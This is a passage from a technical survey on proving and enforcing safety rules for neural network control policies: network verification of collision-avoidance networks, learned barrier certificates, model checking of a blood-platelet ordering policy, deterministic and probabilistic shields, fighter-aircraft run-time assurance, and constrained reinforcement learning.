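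A verifier can check this without following the cart through time.

Their general theorem starts from a control rule that allows several actions in each state and has already been proved safe in differential dynamic logic. The proof supplies an invariant and a formula for the permitted actions, and the formula can also serve as a run-time monitor. If a verifier shows that the network chooses a permitted action in every state that satisfies the invariant, then the system controlled by the network is safe for unlimited time.

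The condition usually contains squares and products, such as v(v − 1)/2, but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose each curve between straight pieces and pass the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier, nnenum. Some of the violations nnenum returns exist only because of the approximation, so the researchers check each one exactly. This is feasible because the network is a single linear formula within any region where each ReLU stays either active or inactive, and the exact check has no more unknowns than the network has inputs. For the aircraft networks, rewriting the condition naively could have produced up to 39 trillion separate problems, while their method produced 19,000.

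They took the region that Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe and applied it to eight networks for vertical collision avoidance, each with 270 ReLUs and each handling one previous advisory. They considered intruders in level flight, 6 to 40 seconds before a possible near collision, and left out the advice "clear of conflict", as the earlier proof had. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, each in about 20 minutes. The other six failed, and the tool listed every region of inputs with a violation, between 5,259 and 49,428 regions per network, in four to five and a half hours.

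In one violation, a pilot is following advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network's advice switches to descending at that rate, and a near collision follows six seconds later. Even the two networks that passed have violations when the intruder is climbing or descending.

These results show more directly than a collision rate could whether the rule binds a network. For level intruders, the rule binds two of the networks but not six others, and the designer knows where those six violate it. The list of violations can guide retraining or show where a fallback controller is needed. Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It did very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because it could fail in rare gusts.

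The method only works if someone has already proved a suitable control rule. For ACAS X, proving the rule took hundreds of hours.

### Following sets of states forward

Reachability analysis needs no invariant in advance. Wang and Zhu used it for programs, and König and colleagues used it for trees. For a network, the tool also has to compute a range for the network's actions over each set of states.

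The sets grow faster than they should. Suppose a network makes the same choices as the program "brake if d is less than 3v, otherwise hold the speed", and the tool starts with a box in which d is 9 or 10 and v is 3 or 4. The network holds the speed at v = 3 and brakes at v = 4, so after one step the cart is at speed 3 and 6 or 7 cells from the wall. But a tool that records only that the network "brakes or holds" in this box has to allow for speeds from 2 to 4 and distances from 5 to 8. The new box contains the state d = 5, v = 4, from which the cart cannot stop, so the tool raises a false alarm. It can avoid this by splitting the box by speed, but then it has more boxes to follow.

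Such errors accumulate over many steps. Teuber and colleagues say these tools' guarantees last seconds rather than minutes or hours. The tools they compared could not prove, without a time limit, that a car would keep a safe distance from the one ahead. Anderson and colleagues had earlier reported that verifiers failed on the networks in their REVEL experiments. A proof without a time limit, like the one for Schilling and colleagues' five-node tree, is more likely if the controller settles quickly.

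### Learned certificates

If nobody can work out an invariant by hand, a second network, B, can learn one. B assigns a number to each state and serves as a barrier certificate. The states with B(s) ≤ 0 form the candidate invariant. A verifier then checks two of the usual conditions for an invariant, that none of these states is unsafe and that no step leads out of the set.

Training only produces a candidate B, which the verifier then checks, so the proof doesn't depend on the training being reliable. If the verifier finds no violation, the proof is as good as one with a hand-made invariant. If it finds a state where B fails, that state can be added to the training data.

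The designer also has to check that the invariant contains the starting states, because a network B that is positive everywhere satisfies the other two conditions but leaves the invariant empty.

A Lyapunov function V certifies that a controller reaches a goal. It is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step. For example, if a controller halves its distance from a target at 0 at each step, so that position x becomes x/2, then V(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) is a Lyapunov function. This V is a network of two ReLUs that computes |x|, which halves at each step.

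*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a yearly competition for network verifiers that now includes both kinds of certificate. Its "cersyve" problems concern barrier certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each problem merges the policy, environment model and certificate into one ReLU network, and the verifier must check both conditions over an entire bounded state space. Most other problems in the competition cover only small neighbourhoods of chosen inputs.

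Another set of problems concerns a Lyapunov function for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. The environment model is also a small network, trained to approximate the quadrotor's physics, so that ReLUs are the only nonlinearity to handle. A proof therefore holds for the approximation, and would apply to a real quadrotor only if someone also bounded the approximation's error. Certificates for systems that evolve in continuous time are harder still to verify. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues wrote that nobody had verified learned certificates of this kind for anything beyond simple linear controllers.

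### Model checking in a finite environment

When an environment has finitely many states, a verifier can query the network for its action in each relevant state without analysing the weights. The tool COOL-MC (Gross, 2026) works this way, and its latest application is ordering blood platelets, which expire within about five days.

The model is based on a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. A state records the day of the week, the stock at each age and any order on its way. On weekdays the policy orders between 0 and 30 units, and random demand follows. Gross trained a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, using penalties for shortages and for expired stock. COOL-MC then builds a model of the policy and its environment together:

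1. Start in the initial state and ask the network for its action.
2. Add every state that could follow with a probability above zero, together with that probability.
3. Repeat for each new state until no more appear.

The result is a Markov chain, a system with probabilities but no choices left. The full environment has 1,684,220 states, but only 5,209 are reachable under this policy. Storm, a standard program for analyzing such chains, then calculates the probability of any event of interest.

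The probability that the stock runs out within 200 steps is 2.9 percent, so a rule that allows at most 5 percent holds. The calculation includes every possible sequence of demands in the model, so these figures are not estimates from test runs. In about half of the stockouts, the stock drops from five or more units to zero in a single step, which would give the staff no warning.

For this model, Storm could also compute the best possible policy, whose stockout probability is about 3 in 10 billion. The trained network's is far higher. This gap was not visible in the training reward, and nobody would know about it in a larger environment where computing the best policy is infeasible.

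The number of reachable states limits this method, while the size of the network hardly matters. Adding an age class or enlarging the store multiplies the possible states. The proof also covers only the states that can be reached from one initial state in the model, where daily demand never exceeds 20 units. If a delivery accident put the blood bank in a state outside that set, the guarantee would not apply.

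### How large a network can be

In the 2026 competition, the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. Verifiers have improved greatly since Reluplex. In 2017, its proofs for distant intruders took an average of 2.7 hours per network, while the competition now allows about two minutes for each ACAS Xu problem.

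The problems differ enormously in size, as this selection from Ladner and colleagues shows.

| Problem | Inputs that the rule covers | Weights in the network | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier certificates for control | every state in a bounded space | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | wide ranges of encounters | 13,000 | 5 |
| Taxiing an aircraft by camera | regions of position and heading | 203,000 | 4 |
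| Classifying CIFAR-100 images | slight changes to one image | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Classifying images with VGGNet16 | changes to some or all pixels of one image | 138 million | 150,528 |

The networks with millions of weights are at the bottom, where the rule covers only small changes to a single image. Under such changes, most neurons stay active or stay inactive, so few have to be split into separate cases. A rule for a policy has to hold over a wide range of states, across which many neurons switch. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues considered their 270 ReLUs close to the limit for properties of that kind. The taxiing problem has only four inputs because a second network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings. The proof therefore covers only images that this second network can generate.

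A verifier is also a program, and it can be wrong. The competition organisers deduct 150 points for an incorrect answer and give 10 for a correct one. Even so, they recorded 94 incorrect answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, 58 from nnenum, and one from the winner. These counts include violations reported without a valid example. Some errors come from rounding, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while a deployed network computes with rounded ones, and the results can differ when the network is close to breaking a rule. A claimed violation is easy to check by running the network, but it is harder to check a claim that no violation exists. The organisers eventually want every tool to support such a claim with a proof that a separate program can check.

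## Does the rule hold when a monitor overrides the policy?

A proof about a network gets harder as the network grows, and it no longer applies once the weights change. A shield avoids both problems because it checks only the actions that the network proposes. The designer then has to prove properties of the shield, which can be far simpler than the network.

### Shielding as a game

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, construct a shield by solving a game between the agent and its environment. The agent picks an action, and the environment may respond in any way the environment model allows. The agent loses if the system reaches an unsafe state. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the agent can keep the system out of unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does.

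A computer can find this region by working backwards, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe:

1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Mark every state in which, for each action the agent could take, the environment has some response that leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new. The unmarked states are the winning region.

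The running time grows linearly with the size of the game. The shield then allows an action if every possible response leaves the system in the winning region.

In the cart example, each action has only one outcome, so the environment has no choice of moves. Step 1 marks the states with d < 0. A cart that brakes from speed v still moves v − 1 cells, so the first pass of step 2 adds every state with d < v − 1. The next pass adds those with d < (v − 1) + (v − 2), and the marking stops at d < v(v − 1)/2. The unmarked states form the winning region, which is the invariant φ found earlier by hand.

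At d = 10 and v = 4, holding speed requires a distance of at least 10 and accelerating requires at least 15, so the shield allows the cart to hold its speed or brake but blocks acceleration. If the cart holds its speed, it reaches d = 6, where the shield allows only braking, and it stops exactly at the wall. If it accelerated instead, it would reach d = 5 with v = 5, and even constant braking would take it to d = 1 and then to d = −2, past the wall.

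The game matters more when the environment is uncertain. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a hot-water tank that must neither run dry nor reach 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second whether it is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the learner from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at the highest inflow and no outflow would add 6 litres. It also opens the valve when the level gets too low. Between these limits, the learner can find out which levels keep heating cheap. Because the three-second rule depends on when the valve last moved, the game's states include that information. The game has 602 states, and building the shield took less than a second.

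### Removing actions or correcting them

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses. A *preemptive* shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions. For the cart at d = 10 and v = 4, this list is "brake" and "hold", as in the partial program whose lists came from φ. A *post-posed* shield lets the policy choose any action and replaces it only if it is not allowed. If the policy chooses to speed up, the shield might substitute "hold".

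Preemptive shielding needs a policy that can accept a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that several standard algorithms, including PPO, have versions that can do this. Post-posed shielding also works with a network that was trained without a shield. The shield can replace a forbidden action with a fixed safe one or, if the network ranks its actions, with the highest-ranked action that is allowed. Both methods enforce the same rule, but the choice between them matters more in training, where it affects what the policy learns about its mistakes.

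In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, the shield and the network used different inputs. The test used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine collects divers and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The network saw only images of the screen, while the shield read the depth, the oxygen and the number of divers from the simulator. The shield required the submarine to surface in time and prevented it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The shielded agent learned as well as the unshielded one and never broke either rule.

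### Why the network's choice does not matter

Let W be the winning region, and suppose the system starts in W.

- In every state of W, the shield allows at least one action. By definition, the agent has a way to avoid losing from there, and the first action of that plan must keep the system in W, whatever the environment does.
- The system carries out only allowed actions, so the next state is again in W.
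- W also contains no unsafe state. It is therefore an inductive invariant of the shielded system, which never reaches an unsafe state.

The network affects only which of the allowed actions the system takes, so the rule would still bind if the network were retrained or replaced, or even if an attacker chose the proposals. The proof assumes that the environment model includes everything the real environment can do, and that the shield reads the state correctly and acts in time.

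Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some behaviour the model allows could then lead to a violation that no later action can prevent. The shield would never override a cart policy that always stays in φ.

This method suits rules that say what must never happen, including missed deadlines. A rule such as "the drone eventually reaches its destination" is different, because no finite run can break it. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can stop the drone from draining its battery too far to arrive. But it cannot make the drone set off without some further assumption about the policy. Andre and Russell's mail robot could still have loitered under such a shield.

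The proof also works for an inductive invariant smaller than W, because the controller for which the invariant was proved always supplies an allowed action. This is useful for systems with real-valued states, where a computer cannot mark states one by one.

### Zhu and colleagues: a program as the shield

Zhu and colleagues build shields for such systems by extracting a program from the network. The designer first writes a sketch. For the pendulum it is

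return θ₁η + θ₂ω,

where η is the angle from upright, ω is the angular velocity, and the search has to find the numbers θ₁ and θ₂. The search begins with both at 0. It shifts them slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, then runs both variants in the simulator. It compares how closely each one matches the network's actions in the states it visits, with a large penalty for unsafe states, and moves towards the better one. The result was −12.05η − 5.87ω, so a pendulum that leans and falls to one side gets a push towards the other.

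For the proof, the designer then chooses the highest degree of the barrier certificate, usually 4, and a solver looks for the coefficients of a polynomial E(η, ω) that meets the conditions described earlier. If it finds them, the states with E ≤ 0 form an invariant φ for the program.

A single linear program often cannot be proved safe from every starting state, so Zhu and colleagues add a counterexample loop:

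1. Pick a starting state that no invariant covers yet.
2. Search for a program and an invariant for all the starting states.
3. If the proof fails, halve the size of the region around the chosen state and try again with only the starting states inside it.
4. If the proof succeeds, store the program with its invariant, and return to step 1 until the invariants cover every starting state.

The Duffing oscillator illustrates this. Its two state variables, x and y, must both stay between −5 and 5. The first program, 0.39x − 1.41y, had an invariant that left out the starting state x = 2.249, y = 2. The loop then found a second program, 0.88x − 2.34y, whose invariant includes that state, and the two invariants together cover all the starting states. The final program runs 0.39x − 1.41y inside the first invariant and 0.88x − 2.34y in the part of the second invariant outside the first. It is safe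 because each formula keeps the system inside its own invariant. The loop may run forever if the regions keep shrinking, but it finished on all 15 of the main benchmarks.

All this proves the program safe. Zhu and colleagues warn that such a proof "does not automatically lift to a safety argument of the neural network". They therefore run the network with a shield that does the following at each step:

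1. Predict the next state under the network's action, using the environment model.
2. If that state is in φ, carry out the network's action.
3. Otherwise, carry out the program's action.

### How often the shields stepped in

Zhu and colleagues tested each system in 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps, or 5 million decisions. With the pendulum's original limit of 90 degrees, the shield never intervened. They then tightened the limits on the angle and the angular velocity to 30 and built a new shield for the same network. Without the shield, the pendulum entered the unsafe region 41 times. The new shield prevented all 41 violations by overriding the network 414 times, about once every 12,000 decisions.

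A platoon of eight cars that must keep safe distances needed more intervention. The network failed 40 times without the shield, and the shield overrode it 1,080 times. The network often produced another unsafe action immediately after a correction, so the program had to act repeatedly until the cars reached a state the network could handle. Zhu and colleagues report that the shield intervened only in states that were actually unsafe.

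The worst case was an oscillator with a filter, a system with 18 variables. Its network failed 371 times, and the shield overrode it 93,703 times, in almost 2 percent of all decisions. Only 74 percent of these overrides prevented an unsafe decision, so about 24,000 were unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues attribute these to the search for the program, in which the penalty for unsafe states outweighs the aim of staying close to the network when the network makes many unsafe decisions.

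The shielded network still settled in fewer steps than the verified program alone on all 15 benchmarks, which is the main reason to keep the network. On the oscillator it took 694 steps on average, compared with 1,135 for the program, and on cart-pole it took 681, compared with 1,913.

For changed environments, the researchers trained larger networks, altered the system and built a new shield without retraining.

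| Change after training | Failures without a shield | Overrides with a shield | Time to build the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 8 | 239 s |
| Pendulum: 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 8,748 | 581 s |
| Pendulum: 0.15 m longer | 76 | 7,060 | 483 s |
| Self-driving car: new obstacle | 203 | 108,320 | 392 s |

Training one of these networks took at least 1,500 seconds, so building a new shield was much quicker than training a new network. But each shield was built from a correct description of the change. If nobody had known that the pendulum was heavier, the old shield would have kept predicting the wrong next states.

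### Accepting a small risk

A shield that allows no risk at all may have to block almost everything. If there is always a tiny chance that a gust blows a drone into a building, every flight path near buildings is forbidden. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore introduced shields that take probabilities into account. In a recent software library for building them, Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action a in state s as

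risk(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · m(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy could achieve from s′. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold, such as 5 percent.

This threshold applies to each action separately, so the risk over a whole run can exceed it. Könighofer and colleagues give a four-step example with a threshold of 0.1. At each step, action A is safe and action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The shield allows B at the first step because the agent could choose A from then on. For the same reason, it allows B at each later step if nothing has gone wrong. The shield therefore permits a policy that always picks B, which fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent.

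The gap can be even larger in longer runs. A risk of 0.1 percent per step adds up to about 63 percent over 1,000 steps and approaches certainty as the number of steps grows without limit. Designers therefore often calculate risk only for a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission. This makes the threshold usable, but the risk still adds up over those steps.

### A limit on the whole run

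*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting the risk of a whole run involves an unavoidable compromise. Suppose a fair coin sends an agent into a left or a right room. Each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the rule allows a total failure probability of 50 percent. A policy that picks the fatal action only in the left room obeys the rule, as does one that picks it only in the right room. But a monitor that permits every action these two policies take also permits a policy that picks the fatal action in both rooms and always fails.

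A shield in the left room has only the history of the current run, which doesn't show what the policy would have done in the right room. If the shield allows the fatal action in both rooms, it lets through the policy that always fails, but if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that obeys the rule. So no shield of this kind can enforce the limit without interfering with some acceptable policy. The conflict disappears when the limit is zero, which is why Alshiekh and colleagues could prove both properties.

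Heck and colleagues examine several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes that the policy would have made the worst possible choices in situations that did not arise. It guarantees the limit, but in their tests it allowed little more than a zero-risk shield. An optimistic shield assumes the best possible choices and cannot guarantee the limit. Between these, they define *saturated* shields, which guarantee the limit and cannot allow any more policies without breaking it. In the coin example, one such shield allows the fatal action on the left but never on the right. Their method approaches a saturated shield by going through logs of an agent's past choices. It allows each choice only if the worst policy that the shield would then permit stays within the limit.

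In one test, a device had to serve requests before its battery ran out, with a 1 percent limit on the probability of failure. An agent that ignored safety failed 47.9 percent of the time, and a shield with a threshold for each step did not reduce this rate. The shield built from logs kept failures to 1 percent while allowing 79 percent of the agent's choices, a small gain over the 77 percent allowed by a zero-risk shield. The gain was larger in a slippery corridor with a 20 percent limit, where the zero-risk shield allowed 2 percent of a similar agent's choices and the shield built from logs allowed 97 percent.

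*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a violation budget instead. The budget starts at p, the highest acceptable probability of a violation during the run. Before each action, the agent must assign every possible next state s′ a budget of at least m(s′), which is 1 if the rule has already been broken. The average of these budgets, weighted by the states' probabilities, must not exceed the current budget.

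In the four-step example with p = 0.1, action B leads to the bad state with probability 0.1, and that state needs a budget of 1. This uses the entire 0.1 and leaves 0 for the other outcome, so the agent can take B only once. With p = 0.2, a budget of about 0.11 remains after one B, which is enough for a second B but leaves only about 0.01 after that. The total probability of failure is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, just under the limit.

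In the general case, the budget averaged over all possible runs never rises above p. No budget is negative, and every run that has broken the rule has a budget of 1, so the share of runs that have broken the rule can never exceed p, however long the runs last.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, if m is exact, their shield permits every policy that respects the limit. This does not contradict Heck and colleagues' result, because here the policy must set budgets for the possible outcomes in advance. In the coin example, the agent must divide the budget between the rooms before the coin lands, such as 1 for the left room and 0 for the right. An ordinary trained network does not produce such budgets, so the researchers train policies with the shield in place and use a heuristic to choose the budgets.

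A guarantee with p = 0.01 still allows an average of 10 violations in 1,000 runs, and a policy may take all the allowed risk in one dangerous move at the start. The guarantee also depends on the probabilities being right. When Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimated them from samples, the limit held only with a stated confidence, which was 95 percent in their experiments. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid a full environment model by learning to estimate whether a routine of several steps will finish safely. Training became considerably safer in their navigation tests, but a learned estimate can be wrong, so it does not provide the same kind of proof.

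### Over-caution

A shield can be too cautious because its invariant covers only part of the winning region. The designer can allow more complicated invariants, but they take longer to find and evaluate. In a separate test on the pendulum, raising the degree of Zhu and colleagues' polynomial from 4 to 8 reduced the overrides from 40,542 to 30,787. For the self-driving car, the same change reduced overrides by only 4 percent and increased the extra running time from 7 to 27 percent. For the eight-car platoon, the solver found no invariant of degree 8 within two hours.

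Over-caution can also come from assuming the worst about the environment. Könighofer and colleagues trained a delivery drone in wind that had a 5 percent chance of displacing it at each step. With a risk threshold of zero, the drone had to fly all the way around a building. Thresholds of 3 and 5 percent, calculated over 20 steps, let it fly between the buildings, though slightly farther from the walls than the unshielded drone flew. With either threshold, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with a threshold of zero or no shield. But the thresholds applied to single decisions, so they did not limit the risk of the whole flight.

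### Delay and the effort of building a model

The shield must finish its check before each action. In Zhu and colleagues' main tests, this added 2 to 10 percent to the running time on 14 of the 15 benchmarks, and 21 percent on the oscillator. Heck and colleagues' slowest shield, a prototype in Python, still handled about 700 decisions per second. Pranger and Könighofer calculate all the risks before training, so the shield only has to look them up at run time.

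If an override takes effect late, the proof has to account for the delay. Suppose the cart keeps its speed for one more step before the brakes respond. Stopping from speed v then takes v + v(v − 1)/2 cells, so at speed 4 the shield must intervene at a distance of 10 cells instead of 6.

Preparing a shield before deployment usually takes more work than running it. The number of states multiplies with each additional variable, and although shielding methods can handle models with billions of states, Könighofer and colleagues expect real applications to need far more. Designers can make the model smaller by leaving out whatever does not affect safety, such as the drone's destination, but they still have to write it. Pranger and Könighofer give this effort and the lack of convenient tools as reasons why shielding has seen little use in reinforcement learning.

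### When no safe action is left

A shield always has a safe action if it allows zero risk, its model is correct, and the system starts in the winning region. If any of these conditions fails, the shield may have no safe action. For example, at d = 1 and v = 4, every action takes the cart through the wall.

A shield that allows some risk can run out of acceptable actions even if its model is correct. Suppose it blocks any action with more than a 5 percent chance of leading to a crash, and one action has a 4 percent chance of leading to a state where a crash is certain. The shield allows that action, and in 4 cases out of 100 the system reaches that state, where every action exceeds the threshold.

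Designers therefore have to decide in advance what happens in such states. Pranger and Könighofer's preemptive shield allows only the actions with the lowest risk. Könighofer and colleagues also mention a fixed response such as braking or landing. These responses can limit the damage, but the original guarantee no longer applies. If even the starting state has no acceptable action, no shield can meet the requirement, so the designer has to relax it or change the system.

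### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

Aerospace engineers call this kind of monitor *run-time assurance*. A well-documented example in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. It monitors a human pilot instead of a learned policy, but the problem is similar because nobody can prove in advance what a pilot will do.

Auto GCAS uses GPS and a digital map of the terrain to check whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it takes control and pulls up. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed it with Lockheed Martin, the system starts this recovery "at the last instant", which limits how often it interferes with deliberate low flying. In one incident described by the US Air Force, a student pilot lost consciousness in a dive with less than four seconds before impact. The aircraft rolled upright, climbed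 at five times the force of gravity and levelled off.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a later count of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The F-35 has had the system since 2019. AFRL says it can prevent 98 percent of ground collisions. These figures are strong evidence that automatic overrides can work in service, but they don't prove that the system works in every state.

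Tests on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for research that an AI pilot can also fly, bring the method closer to learned policies. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a human flew the aircraft while a run-time monitor blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. The monitor completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the safety limits. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a network trained by reinforcement learning flew a simulated VISTA while a monitor steered it away from another aircraft.

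In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used real drones to stand in for spacecraft. Networks trained by reinforcement learning carried out the inspection while a monitor enforced limits on position and velocity.

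## Does the rule hold while the policy is being trained?

Training changes a policy thousands of times, and the learner has to try actions to find out what reward they bring. A crash in a simulator does no damage, but a crash on a real robot can destroy the machine before there is a finished policy to verify. A shield can prevent such crashes from the first step of training. Many designers instead put the rule into the reward or the starting policy, which constrains the learner less firmly.

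### Penalties and limits on average cost

The designer has to guess the right size for a fixed penalty on each violation. For the cart, a crash penalty of 5 was too small and 10 was enough, but few real problems are simple enough to calculate the right penalty in advance.

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the rule separate from the reward. Each action has a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Let J_R(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π and J_C(π) its expected total cost. The learner has to make J_R(π) as large as possible while keeping J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is a limit the designer chooses. If there are several rules, each has its own cost and limit.

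Many algorithms solve this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as an adjustable price for each unit of cost. The learner maximises

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

and after each batch of runs the algorithm updates the price with a small step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)).

The algorithm raises the penalty while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it while the policy is below the limit. The designer no longer has to guess the penalty, but the algorithm finds the right value only by measuring violations during training.

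Even a perfect solution to this problem can break the rule. From rest at 100 cells, the cart needs 20 steps to park but only 14 to go through the wall, so crashing earns six more points than parking. With d = 0.01, the best policy within the limit parks in 99 runs out of 100 and crashes in the other, which raises its average reward from −20 to −19.94. All the violations can also come from a few starting states. If each run begins in one of the cart's 475 permitted starting states, chosen at random, a policy that always crashes from four of them and never from the rest has an average cost of 0.0084, which is also within the limit.

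Some methods that add a shield have the same weakness. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a learned estimate of future cost to restrict the policy's actions. It proves a bound that holds throughout training, but the bound applies only to expected cost and depends on how accurate the estimate is.

### Why rare accidents are hard to learn from

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argue in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that penalties cannot make accidents extremely rare. Suppose a run ends in an accident with probability p and then earns −r, while every other run earns between −1 and 1. Accidents lower the average reward by pr. If pr is much smaller than 1, training may favour a policy that has accidents but completes more overtaking manoeuvres. The designer therefore needs r to be much larger than 1/p to reduce the accident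 rate to p.

Such a penalty makes the average reward very hard to estimate, because the variance of a run's reward is roughly pr². For p = 10⁻⁹ and r = 10¹⁰, the variance is about 10¹¹. The learner would need around 100 billion runs to estimate the average reward with a standard error of 1, even though the rewards of all ordinary runs lie between −1 and 1. Learning is harder still, because the algorithm has to estimate how this average changes with each weight. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, a common way to reduce variance, does not help much because the baseline is just as hard to estimate.

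The learner also needs about 1/p runs, here a billion, to encounter one accident on average. Until it encounters one, the size of the penalty doesn't affect its data. This argument assumes that the accident itself is the only warning. A designer can also penalize near misses, which are more frequent, but the learner is then following a different rule, which may make it too cautious or still allow accidents.

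Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that hard constraints belong outside the learned part. In their example, two streams of traffic merge and some cars have to cross to the other side. A network chooses "Desires": a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to each other car, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. A conventional planner then searches for the path over the next second that best fits these Desires, rejecting any path that leaves the road or comes too close to another car's predicted path. Training changes the Desires but not the planner, so the constraints hold from the first run, as in a partial program. How well they prevent collisions depends on how accurately other drivers' behavior is predicted. The driving test used proprietary software, and the researchers call it a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment.

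### Scenarios that add to the cost

Writing a rule as a cost function can be awkward if the rule concerns a sequence of actions. Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues let the designer write such a rule as a small program instead, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (2022). In scenario-based programming, several of these programs, called scenarios, run side by side. At each step, a scenario can request some events, block others or simply wait. The system carries out an event only if at least one scenario requests it and none blocks it.

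In an ordinary scenario-based program, a blocked event therefore cannot happen. But when Corsi and colleagues' robot chooses a blocked action during training, it still carries out the action, and the training algorithm adds 1 to the cost, which discourages the action without preventing it.

The robot was a small wheeled Turtlebot that had to reach a target without a map, using seven distance readings and the direction and distance of the target. It could move forward or turn 30 degrees left or right. Networks trained in the usual way often reached the target but wasted time on the way, so the researchers wrote three scenarios:

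- After a turn in one direction, block turns in the other until the robot has moved forward.
- Block turns that would add up to more than 180 degrees in one direction.
- Block all turns when the target is straight ahead and the path is clear.

The standard Lagrangian method reduced violations, but its robots often failed to reach the target. Corsi and colleagues therefore kept the penalty weights at zero until the robot had succeeded in more than 60 percent of its last 100 runs. They also capped the combined weight of the penalties at half of the total. This keeps the robot working toward its target, but it also prevents a penalty weight from rising until a persistent violation disappears.

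With all three scenarios, the success rate rose from about 87 to 95 percent, and the unwanted behaviours, which had occurred about 13, 3 and 17 times per run, almost vanished. The researchers then used Marabou, a neural network verifier, to check 60 networks trained with the scenarios and 60 trained without them. It found violations of the first and third rules in all 60 networks trained without the scenarios, and of the second rule in 51 of them.

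| Rule | Proved for | Violation found in | Undecided after 36 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No turning back and forth | 38 of 60 | 22 | 0 |
| No turns beyond 180 degrees | 41 of 60 | 0 | 19 |
| No turning when the path is clear | 34 of 60 | 9 | 17 |

Training with the scenarios made many proofs possible, since no ordinary network passed any of the checks. But 22 of the networks trained this way could still turn back and forth, although this behaviour had almost disappeared from the training runs. The proof establishes that the rule binds the other 38.

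*Enforcing Specific Behaviours via Constrained DRL and Scenario-Based Programming* (Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, describes a policy with zero violations as "almost impossible" and treats the limit as an allowance for violations. The paper also tests fixed penalties. A penalty of 0.1 left too many violations, while a penalty of 1.0 removed them but hurt performance. The method's adjustable penalties kept violations low without hurting performance in this task. Safety rules are often rarely broken, and the researchers expect difficulties with such rules because the few violations give the learner too little feedback.

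### A rule in the starting policy

Another approach is to teach the network the rule before reinforcement learning begins. *Towards Mixed Optimization for Reinforcement Learning with Program Synthesis* (Bhupatiraju, Agrawal and Singh, 2018) proposes a cycle that extracts a program from a network, repairs the program, trains a network to imitate it and then improves that network by reinforcement learning. The cycle can be repeated if the new network no longer reflects the repair.

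They tested part of this cycle on cart-pole, where the highest score is 200. A decision tree extracted from a poor network scored 9. Editing it by hand so that the cart moved in the direction the pole was leaning raised the score to 104, and a further repair raised it to 200. They then copied each repaired tree into a network and trained the network briefly with reinforcement learning. The network copied from the tree with one repair improved from 66 to 79, while the network copied from the final tree fell from 185 to an average of 176.8. That small drop might be chance, and the score measures balance rather than obedience to a rule.

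Further training can overwrite the repair because nothing in the last step protects it. This happened to the skills written into Lehmann's game-playing networks. A rule can survive further training if it is in code that the training cannot change, or if every update also moves the network back towards the rule. The second option, like a penalty, only makes violations less likely.

### Mixing the network with a fixed controller

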